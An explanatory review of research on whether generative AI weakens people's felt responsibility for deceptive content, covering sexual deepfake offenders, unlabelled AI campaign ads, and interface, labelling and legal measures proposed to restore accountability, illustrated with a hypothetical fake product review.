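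Lu and colleagues summarise a study of 389 technology entrepreneurs that deals more directly with deceptive content. Entrepreneurs who used generative AI more also reported more "unethical creativity", which includes fabricating content and devising manipulative marketing. The association was stronger among those who scored high on narcissism and on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for gain. It seems more likely that the tool helped people who were already willing to deceive than that it corrupted its users, although a correlation cannot exclude either explanation.

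Excuses may also come before the use of AI. *Plagiarism or Productivity?* (2026) surveyed 418 students in the Philippines who had used ChatGPT, and treated five of Bandura's excuses, including displaced responsibility, as possible reasons for planning to use it in academic writing. Blaming others had the strongest influence. Many students pointed to unclear rules or to what their classmates were doing. If people who already make such excuses are more likely to use a generator, its users will make more excuses than other people even if using it doesn't cause them to.

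### Why people make and share sexual deepfakes

Researchers have asked people directly whether they have made or shared sexual deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered sexual images of real people. These images can be abusive even if no one believes they are real, so they are only partly a form of deception. In *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, Hedrih (2026) reports that Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed 7,231 adults in Australia, the UK and the US. About 3.2% said they had made, shared or threatened to share such images without the person's consent.

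People gave different reasons for making the images and for sharing them:

| | Making | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Most common reasons | Experimenting with the technology, showing off | For fun or as a joke |
| Wanted to destroy the person's reputation | 22% | 26% |
| Wanted financial gain | 12% | 20% |

Since 3.2% of the sample is only about 230 people, small differences in the table may be due to chance. Some offenders will also have lied or left out their worst motives. Still, the most common reasons suggest that curiosity about the tool can lead someone to make an image, while sharing it depends more on having an audience.

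The survey had no question about how responsible offenders felt. Its question about sharing covered any fake image a person had "posted, sent, or shown", which appears to combine sharing images people had made themselves with passing on somebody else's. The published percentages therefore do not show how many people who made an image also spread it.

For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, Flynn, Powell and colleagues interviewed ten Australian offenders in June 2024. Some said AI tools had made the images easy to create, which Flynn and colleagues interpret as shifting blame to the technology. Others called the images a joke or said the victim deserved it. One offender belonged to an online group in which up to 20 people edited and circulated images from a woman's subscription account. The group decided she was "fair game" because she had posted the originals herself.

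Some of the same people were proud of what they had made. One described "a little God like buzz" at being able to create such an image. Another said that friends were in awe and asked how he did it, and that he felt "self-pride in the image". These offenders took credit for the result while playing down the harm, much as the seller might be pleased with her imaginary spaniel owner and feel no guilt. They do not sound like people who lost their sense of agency because a machine did the work.

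All ten had both made and shared images, but this is weak evidence of how often making them leads to sharing them. Recruiters were looking for people who had committed deepfake abuse, and someone who made an image and told nobody may be less likely to volunteer. Flynn and colleagues suggest that easy tools draw in people who would not otherwise have offended. This could be true of three of the ten, but the other seven had also abused real intimate images and had not needed a generator to start.

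*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Misuse* (Wintmölle, Meier and Maier, 2024) suggests that offenders may assign responsibility to the AI itself because it seems human-like, which is different from blaming a tool for being easy to use. It proposes treating this as a new form of moral disengagement. The researchers planned one study to develop a way of measuring it and another to test whether it helps to explain misuse. A search found no published results from either study, so the idea remains a hypothesis.

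### What silence about AI can reveal

According to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (October 2026), the Wesleyan Media Project had by 11 October found 220 political campaign videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% of them did not disclose the use of AI. The real share is probably higher, because researchers can miss AI-made videos that carry no label.

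The figure is not evidence that most of the makers felt no responsibility for misleading voters. Campaigns' uses of AI ranged from replacing stock footage to fabricating a monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. A maker who generates a shot of a wheat field may see nothing to disclose. Candidates, consultants and editors also work on the same ad and may feel differently about it.

People have good reason to keep quiet about AI even when their content is honest:

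- Knight, Bart and Yang (2025) found that readers thought less of a review when told that AI had written it, whether or not it had. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers described the reviews as based on verified customer experiences, so readers seem to have suspected a fake.
- The University of Michigan describes an experiment with more than 1,300 people, who judged the sender of a message much more harshly if they knew that AI had written it. They called such senders lazy and insincere.
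- Niszczota and Gruetzner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, let participants destroy some of the earnings of people who had used a language model for a task. The more someone had relied on the model, the more participants punished them.

Disclosure can also limit how far content spreads. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which people were less willing to share headlines labelled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false. A campaign that wants supporters to share its AI-generated video therefore has a reason to leave out the label.

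Guilt can lead people to stay silent about using AI. *Feeling Guilty Being a c(ai)borg* (2025) argues that using AI, especially for writing, feels like cheating to many people. They may say nothing out of shame, but people with a clear conscience may also say nothing because disclosure never occurred to them. If 70% of makers in both groups stayed silent, a maker's silence would be no evidence of how they felt. To learn anything from silence, researchers would need to know how much more common it is among people who feel less responsible, which they can't learn by counting unlabelled videos.

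### Attitudes, money, partisanship and ease

There are also simpler explanations than weaker felt responsibility for why people make and spread deceptive content. One, at least for sexual deepfakes, is their attitude to the victim. Edith Cowan University's *Attitudes, not personality, may drive deepfake pornography creation* describes a survey of 213 heterosexual men. Those who excused or minimised the harm of sharing intimate images were more likely to say they would create a deepfake, while narcissism and similar traits made no difference. This is moral disengagement, but the excuse is about the harm to the victim, so it would apply equally to an image made by hand.

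The men also said they would be more willing to target a celebrity than someone they knew, but offenders in the survey by Umbach and colleagues most often targeted current or former partners. It may be easier to imagine creating such an image when the target is a stranger, but revenge, jealousy and opportunity all involve people one knows. This contrast is a reason not to rely on what people say they would do.

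Financial gain can motivate people to deceive even if AI doesn't make them feel less responsible. A fifth of those who shared sexual deepfakes said they did it for financial gain, and four of the 15 victims whom Flynn and colleagues interviewed described demands for payment. Similarly, a seller would profit from a fake review regardless of who wrote it or how responsible the seller felt.

Partisanship is harder to assess, because the count of campaign videos did not measure what their makers believed. A campaign worker who thinks the other side would ruin the country may see a misleading video as a service to voters, and so feel both responsible for it and proud of it. Campaigns also had actors, editors and a strong motive to embarrass their opponents long before generative AI. Nobody can tell how much AI changed their willingness to mislead without knowing which videos they would have made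 anyway.

Ease of production has the best support. Participants in an experiment by Li and colleagues were willing to give up an average of 85 cents of a $3 payment to have ChatGPT write a first draft, but only 10 cents to have it polish their own. The essays involved no lie, so relief from guilt cannot explain why participants valued the draft. Many sellers will presumably let a model write dishonest reviews for the same reason, to avoid the work of writing them.

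AI-generated fakes are also convincing enough to be worth posting. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models as ‘Hidden Persuaders’* that neither people nor machines could distinguish fake product reviews written by language models from real ones. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) links AI writing to more engagement, a possible further reward for people who post it, but does not show that AI caused the increase.

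### Whether prompting predicts spreading

People who make deceptive content with AI are probably more likely than others to post such content. Few people would generate a fake review just to read it, and the entrepreneurs who used more AI reported fabricating more. This link could help a marketplace decide which accounts to check.

There is no good evidence that prompting a model makes people more willing to spread a deception. Starting from an AI draft seems to make people less willing to take responsibility for misinformation in it, but no study has tracked whether they go on to post it. The closest test of whether people behave worse when a model wrote their words is the promise experiment by Bogliacino and colleagues, in which participants kept promises ChatGPT wrote for them about as often as promises they wrote themselves. Curiosity, profit and saved effort can explain most of what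 offenders and users report, though a loss of felt responsibility could also contribute.

Surveys of how common the behaviour is also don't show whether generators have created new offenders or given existing ones a faster tool. A 2022 survey that Flynn and colleagues cite found that around 8% of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the UK admitted making, sharing or threatening to share digitally altered sexual images. That is more than twice the 3.2% in 2026, but the earlier figure covered digital alteration in general, while the later one covered only AI and a different set of countries.

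## Interface designs meant to restore accountability

Designers have begun to build tools meant to keep users feeling responsible, although researchers have not settled whether generative AI makes people less honest. Some tools make users do more of the work so that the result feels like their own. Others would make users specify exactly what a text should claim, ask them to think about right and wrong before posting, or leave a record that other people can check. Experiments on generated text have mostly measured users' sense of ownership, while experiments on honesty have mostly used headlines and tax games without generative AI.

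### Making users do more of the work

An interface can involve users by making them write more. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, 32 people each produced four short stories of 150 to 200 words. They wrote one unaided and prompted GPT-3.5 for the other three, with a different word limit for each prompt. They rated each story from 1 to 7 for personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a single score.

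| How the story was made | Average ownership score |
|---|---|
| Prompt of 3 words | 1.96 |
| Prompt of 50 to 100 words | 3.95 |
| Prompt of 150 to 200 words | 4.65 |
| Written without AI | 6.31 |

A prompt of 50 to 100 words closed nearly half of the gap in felt ownership between a three-word prompt and an unaided story, and a prompt of 150 to 200 words closed about 60% of it. In a second experiment with 34 people, prompts of 200 to 250 words, longer than the story itself, produced no more ownership than prompts of 150 words. One participant complained that if you form the whole story yourself, the model is "just washing away your work". The ownership score mixes responsibility with feelings such as emotional connection, so a higher average may not mean people felt much more responsible.

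Few people would use a chatbot that required 150 words for every request, so Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, tried two softer methods with 29 people. In one, users with short prompts had to hold down the submit button for up to 60 seconds. In the other, they had to move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. The penalty shrank as the prompt grew, so a 15-word prompt required 54 seconds of holding or 203 slider movements, and a 150-word prompt required neither.

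| Way of submitting the prompt | Median prompt length | Median ownership score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary button | 15 words | 28 |
| Press and hold | 35 words | 41 |
| Slider | 49 words | 47.5 |

Everyone used the ordinary button first, so part of the rise may have come from practice. The effect on ownership was also fairly small. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (the conditions make no consistent difference) to 1 (everyone ranks them the same way), is 0.17 when calculated from the published test statistic, although the paper gives 0.13. With each method, 16 of the 29 participants submitted a prompt of the same length as the one they first tried to send. Both methods also made the task more frustrating.

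In a follow-up with 30 people, Joshi and Vogel added AI suggestions for expanding the prompt, such as a question about how the characters' relationship affects the story. Median prompt length rose to at least 150 words under both methods, but ownership was not significantly higher than without suggestions. In both experiments, ownership was more closely related to mental effort than to the number of words. The shampoo seller could therefore meet a word minimum with remarks about tone and scent, or hold down a button while thinking about something else, without feeling more involved in the review.

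Who writes first may also matter. In *Whodunit?* (Sharma and Mehler, 2025), 60 people wrote emails and stories with AI, and felt more ownership when they started the text than when the AI drafted it. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) attached the AI's comments to particular passages instead of listing them in a chat window. Writers made more targeted revisions and reported more control and ownership, but had to think harder.

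*Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) proposes five patterns for preserving authorship. The AI should offer text only when asked, limit each suggestion to about a sentence, imitate the writer's style, present itself as a coach rather than a co-author, and show its suggestions in a different colour until the writer accepts them. The researchers built a text editor with these features and had 176 people write an email unaided, a business proposal with plain AI suggestions, and a cover letter with an AI coach called Emma.

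Compared with the email, ownership on a seven-point scale was about 1 point lower for the proposal and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. The three writing tasks also differed from each other, so these comparisons cannot show whether the coach helped. Every AI-assisted task used short, coloured suggestions on request, so the experiment did not test those features either. Zhang and colleagues properly tested only style imitation, which they gave to a randomly chosen half of participants. It raised ownership by 0.43 points.

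Participants whose style the AI imitated also accepted about five percentage points more of its text. They felt that the writing was more their own, even though the AI had written more of it. A tool that learned the seller's phrasing might likewise make a fake review feel more like her own, without her doing any more work or reading it more closely.

### Correcting the model's assumptions

Users can also take part before the AI generates anything. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) describes a system that displays the model's assumptions about a request and lets the user change them. It draws a diagram with solid borders around things the user mentioned and dashed borders around things the model added. For a prompt about a cat hosting a party for a bunny, the model might add a patio, which would appear with a dashed border. The system also presents questions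 with three to five possible answers, and generates the picture, story or video only afterwards.

This directly addresses one kind of opacity. If the seller asked such a system for a review, she might see dashed borders around mentions of a spaniel, an itchy coat and a repeat purchase, and could no longer say she hadn't noticed these details.

Wang and Pushkarna tested the system with eight people from their own institution, who spent half an hour making whatever they liked. Participants then rated its effect from 1 (diminished) to 5 (augmented), with 3 meaning no change.

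| What participants rated | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Sense of agency | 4.09 |
| Sense of control | 3.89 |
| Ownership | 3.22 |
| Authorship (willingness to claim public credit) | 2.75 |

These numbers are only a first impression because they come from eight colleagues, with no comparison group. Half of the participants felt a lot of ownership, but one who had chosen between options at every step felt none and was no longer sure the result was what they had originally wanted.

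Each question also has a "You Decide" button, which hands the choice back to the model. This is sensible for a colour scheme, but a seller who would rather not say whether her reviewer exists could also press it, leaving her request as vague as before.

### Making users state the claim

A stricter interface would remove that button for factual claims. Before generating anything, it could ask the seller who the reviewer is, whether they used the shampoo and what happened. Before she posts the review, it could ask her about each claim in the draft, such as "Did the writer buy this shampoo for a spaniel?"

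The wording matters because software usually cannot determine whether a claim is true. A warning that names a false claim works only if the system already has evidence that it is false, as a marketplace might when it has no record of a sale. Asking the seller whether the claim is true requires no such evidence. If she answers no, the system can stop the post, and if she answers yes to a false claim, she has told a direct lie in her own name. The question would also catch claims she has never checked, such as a promise that the itching stops within a week, because she would have to answer yes, no or "I don't know".

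None of the writing studies above tested either step on generated content that was meant to deceive. Wang and Pushkarna's system is the closest, but its users had no reason to deceive anyone. The case for explicit claims rests on the die-roll experiments. Köbis and colleagues found far more honesty when people wrote rules than when they set goals, and Engelmann and colleagues found that labelling the ends of a dial "honesty" and "cheating" nearly tripled the share of people who chose the honest end. Didion and colleagues also recommended interfaces that make people reflect on their responsibility, but did not test one.

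These designs may have only a modest effect. In the Warwick Business School figures, people were only slightly more willing to mislead others indirectly than to tell a direct lie. If that gap carried over to reviews, blocking indirect deception would stop some dishonest sellers, but not most. Users might also learn to click "yes" without reading, as they do with cookie notices.

A fair test would compare the question that names the claim with a plain "Post this review?" that takes just as long to answer. Otherwise researchers could mistake the effect of a delay for the effect of naming the claim. Joshi and Vogel cite a study in which delays encouraged people to reflect before posting on social media. Researchers would also have to count users who abandoned the tool and posted the same review another way.

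### Thinking about right and wrong before posting

Teaching people to recognise misinformation, as many campaigns do, doesn't help when they already know that what they are sharing is false. According to a reanalysis of survey data in *Supplemental Information for Moral Deliberation Reduces People's Intentions to Share Headlines*, British social media users expected to share a political claim 17.5% of the time even when they had recognised it as false.

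*Moral Deliberation Reduces People's Intentions to Share Headlines* (Effron, Qiu and Shulman, 2026) tested a remedy in five experiments with 2,509 British and American social media users. Participants who listed reasons why sharing a headline would be ethical or unethical were less willing to share fake news about business, health and politics than those who received no such prompt, deliberated about something other than morality, or thought about morality without deliberating. The effect held even when the news was labeled as false.

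The procedure had the opposite effect on real news, so it did not simply make people cautious about everything. It also worked better on fake headlines that suited participants' politics, which they were presumably most tempted to share. The effect persisted after a delay. Moral judgements statistically accounted for it, though this evidence has the usual weakness of mediation analysis.

This is the best evidence that a short exercise can discourage people from spreading something they know to be false. But participants reported only what they intended to do, and somebody else had written the headlines. The seller wrote the request herself and would profit from the result. She might also find it easy to list reasons in her favour, for example that the shampoo is good and that her competitors all do the same.

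Effron and Raj (2020), in *Misinformation and Morality*, found that people thought it less unethical to publish and share a fake headline if they had seen it before, even when it was clearly labeled as fake and they did not believe it. By analogy, a seller could find an invented testimonial less objectionable by the fifth draft. If so, requiring users to revise more would undermine prompts to consider the ethics of what they are writing, so an interface should probably show such a prompt before the first draft as well as after the last.

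With an honesty oath, people commit to being honest instead of giving reasons. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty* (Zickfeld et al., 2025) tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people, who earned money in an online game and then declared it for tax. Ten oaths significantly improved compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The best nearly halved tax evasion, which implies that people without an oath evaded somewhat more than 17% of what they owed.

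The other 11 oaths had no significant effect, and neither experts nor laypeople could predict which would work best, so a company that writes its own pledge could easily be wrong to assume it works. Phrasing matters, as Young (2025) writes in *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?*, a summary for the British Psychological Society.

Unlike Effron and colleagues, Zickfeld and colleagues measured what people did when they could earn money by lying. However, their participants filled in the tax declaration themselves, whereas a generator would let them leave the false part to a machine. Better compliance after an oath also does not show whether the oath made people feel more responsible, reminded them of a rule or made them worry about getting caught.

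### Labels and provenance records

Other designs make the use of AI visible to readers, platforms or regulators. They could deter deception even if users feel no more responsible for it, as long as users expect someone to look.

A label usually depends on the writer's cooperation. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave each of 727 people one imaginary situation in which someone had used AI to write. Participants took the position of either the reader or the writer and said whether the writer needed to disclose the AI's involvement.

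Writers and readers disagreed most when the AI had taken the lead. The odds that a writer thought disclosure necessary were then about 80% lower than the odds for a reader. When the writer had deliberately steered the AI, the published coefficients imply a difference of only about 5% (with the other features of the situation set to their low levels). Letting the AI lead made readers want disclosure more and writers see less need for it. A seller who just types "help this listing sell" might therefore be less inclined to disclose the AI's role than one who steers it closely, even though buyers would want disclosure more.

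Fang and colleagues suggest that platforms could automatically draft a disclosure statement from a record of how the writer used AI, or display a reminder about honesty when someone tries to post without a disclosure. They tested neither idea, and their participants only imagined that they had written something.

Provenance records, which show where each part of a text came from, would depend less on what the writer chooses to admit. Zhang and colleagues' editor logged every suggestion that a participant accepted, but the accepted words turned black like the rest of the draft, so the finished text did not show which words came from the AI. The researchers propose that future tools display a running percentage of AI text and put lasting marks on AI passages.

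A record of the prompt would reveal more about the seller's intent than the percentage of text written by AI. "Write as a customer whose dog stopped itching" is good evidence of what she intended, while "90% AI" could equally describe a review by an honest customer who writes poor English. Toolmakers could store prompts, but a marketplace would not normally see them, and many users would object if it did.

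### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide generators to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. People who use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose that text is AI-generated if a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

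The Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to add the marks, so some tools may still lack them in late 2026.

These rules would do little about the shampoo review. It is not a deepfake, and dog shampoo is unlikely to count as a matter of public interest, so the seller would not have to label the text under Article 50. A machine-readable mark might help a marketplace find the review, but rewriting a few sentences can weaken a mark hidden in the choice of words. A mark would also show only that a model produced the text, not that the review is false.

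The exception for editorial responsibility is more relevant to felt responsibility than the labels are. It lets publishers omit a label if someone takes responsibility for the text. Researchers could test whether taking responsibility in this way makes people check the text more carefully or only gives them a reason to drop the label.

US regulators tried to restrict a tool itself when the FTC brought a case against Rytr in September 2024. The final order followed in December. According to JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider*, part of the FTC's legal theory was that Rytr had posted no reviews but had allegedly given other people the means to deceive. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* reports that the FTC argued the "likely only use" of the review feature was to produce fake reviews. Rytr admitted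 no liability, but it had to stop offering the feature and keep records for the regulator.

Two commissioners dissented. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, who later became chair, objected to treating a generative tool as illegal because people might misuse it. That view prevailed on 22 December 2025, when the FTC set the Rytr order aside. Inside Privacy's *FTC sets aside Rytr final order* describes this as the agency's first action under the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which requires the agency to look for past orders that unduly burden AI innovation. The commission also found that the order had brought consumers no benefit.

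The order was a poor test of whether removing a review button reduces fake reviews, because it lasted about a year and bound only one company, whose users could have turned to a general chatbot instead. The reversal has left American law aimed mainly at the people who write, buy or post fake reviews, so it matters more whether those people feel responsible or expect to be caught.

### The penalty for admitting to AI

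Designs that rely on disclosure face a problem, because others often penalize people who admit to using AI. Niszczota and Gruetzner measured this penalty by letting participants spend their own money to destroy some or all of another person's £1 bonus. Participants gained nothing by doing so. The other person had earned the bonus by correctly counting emojis in five pictures, sometimes with a language model's help.

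| Tasks done with the model | Bonus destroyed when use was visible | Bonus destroyed when use was self-reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| All five | 35.8% | 32.3% |

People who claimed not to have used the model lost slightly more than people who visibly had not, so participants seem to have doubted some of the claims. But someone who had used the model for every task would still lose less by denying it (about 12p) than by admitting it (about 32p), so lying would save them about 20p out of £1.

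Counting emojis is not much like writing, and people may resent help more in a task that is purely about effort. Participants also judged every level of AI use one after another, which drew attention to the differences between levels. Nobody could stay silent about using AI, which is what most people who want to hide it would do.

In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) showed 647 people an email and varied what participants knew about its origin. Participants thought worse of the sender when they knew AI had written the message. When nobody mentioned AI, they thought as highly of the sender as when they knew the sender had written it. They still judged the sender too favorably when the researchers pointed out that AI might have been involved. Yet 46% of participants had used AI tools to write messages in the previous two weeks.

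Zhu and Molnar compare this with what a careful reader would do. If the reader cannot tell who wrote a message, the impression of the sender should be an average of the impressions they would form if they knew, weighted by probability:

impression = (chance a human wrote it × impression of a human writer) + (chance AI wrote it × impression of an AI user).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers would give 80 points to someone who wrote a message personally and 50 to someone who used AI, and that AI writes 30% of such messages. A reader who allowed for possible AI use would give the sender of an unlabelled message 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71 points. Zhu and Molnar's participants behaved as if they would give about 80. With readers like them, a sender who used AI gains about 30 points by not disclosing it, instead of 21, and so is more tempted to stay silent.

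A voluntary label therefore selects for people who are unusually honest or unaware of the penalty for disclosing. It could also teach everyone else to conceal their use of AI, which may make them less honest about other things. For reviews, a marketplace might do better to verify the purchase than to ask how the review was written. In Knight and colleagues' study, telling readers that a review was verified largely removed the penalty.

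### Ownership is not honesty

The designs with the most evidence on generated text increase users' sense of ownership, but it is far from clear that ownership makes people honest. Someone can feel that a text is entirely their own and know that it is false, as con artists who write their own letters do.

Rose and colleagues' experiment links ownership to a stronger sense of responsibility, as does research on organisations. A seller who feels that a product description is hers may check the ingredients more carefully before she publishes it. This could reduce the number of false claims that people pass on because they did not check.

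Deliberate deception is different because the seller already knows that the customer does not exist. A stronger sense of ownership over the text could make her reluctant to use it dishonestly, but it could equally make her fond of it. In Joshi and Vogel's first experiments, 12 of 32 people ranked the story they had written unaided as their favourite, although their ratings of its quality were no higher than for the AI stories. Joshi and Vogel suggest that people may prefer something simply because it is theirs. They also cite research in which writers believed that a collaborator's edits made a text worse while their own edits improved the collaborator's text.

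People who feel they own a text can also be territorial about it. If a marketplace flagged the seller's review, she might readily give up a three-word effort but argue for one that had taken her half an hour. Credit and guilt do not always go together, however. The offenders interviewed by Flynn and colleagues, for example, were proud of their sexual deepfakes.

None of this shows that ownership makes deception worse. The evidence on preferences and territorial habits comes from honest writing, and nobody has measured them with a text that the writer knew to be false. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to write short or long prompts for a misleading product description, then offering them a chance to withdraw it. People who wrote long prompts should withdraw the description more often if ownership supports honesty, but withdraw it less often and defend it more if ownership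 makes them protective.

Until someone runs such a test, researchers should not take a higher ownership score as a sign that an interface has restored accountability. They should judge a design meant to reduce deception by how many false claims people post.

### A posting flow for the fake review

Suppose a writing tool and a marketplace combined the more promising ideas into one sequence to discourage the seller. The table shows each step she would meet and what evidence there is for it. Nobody has tested the whole sequence.

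| Step | What happens | Tested or untested |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pledge | When she opens a reviewer's account, the marketplace asks her to promise that she will review only products she has used as a customer. | Tested in a tax game, where about half of the oaths worked. Untested for reviews. |
| 2. Statement of claims | The writing tool asks who the reviewer is, whether they used the shampoo and what happened. | Untested as a way to reduce deception. |
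| 3. Refusal | If she says that there is no customer, the tool declines to write a testimonial. | Tested with specific bans on misreporting die rolls and income. Untested for this rule. |
| 4. Marked draft | The tool highlights every detail that she did not supply, such as the spaniel. | Eight people tried a similar display before generation. Untested for deception. |
| 5. Moral reflection | Before posting, the marketplace asks her to type a reason why it would be right or wrong to publish the review. | Tested on intentions to share headlines. Untested for a person's own generated text. |
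| 6. Claim check | The marketplace asks whether each factual claim is true, including the claim that the writer bought the shampoo. | Untested. |
| 7. Purchase check | The marketplace looks for a matching order and keeps a record of her answers. | Tested only for its effect on readers' trust. Untested as a way to stop sellers. |

The seller begins with "help this listing sell". The tool prompts her to specify whose experience the text should describe, so she can no longer leave that to the model. If she admits that there is no customer, the tool offers to write an ordinary product description. Or she may invent a customer called Ann with an itchy spaniel. The tool cannot detect that Ann is imaginary, but the seller has now made her up herself.

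She could also skip steps 2 to 4 by using another company's model and pasting in the result. She would still face the marketplace's steps, because she has to post the review there. At step 6 the marketplace would ask her directly whether she bought the shampoo for a spaniel, and she would have to say yes. At step 7 it would find no order under Ann's name.

That last check could stop her even if she felt no guilt, so a marketplace that only wants fewer fake reviews might start with it. To learn whether the other steps change how responsible people feel, a marketplace would have to introduce each one separately, for randomly chosen accounts, and ask some users about responsibility before they decide whether to post.

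Honest customers would have to answer the same questions. The marketplace could spare most of these customers by skipping steps 5 and 6 whenever it finds a matching order, but someone who bought the shampoo in a pet shop would still have to answer.
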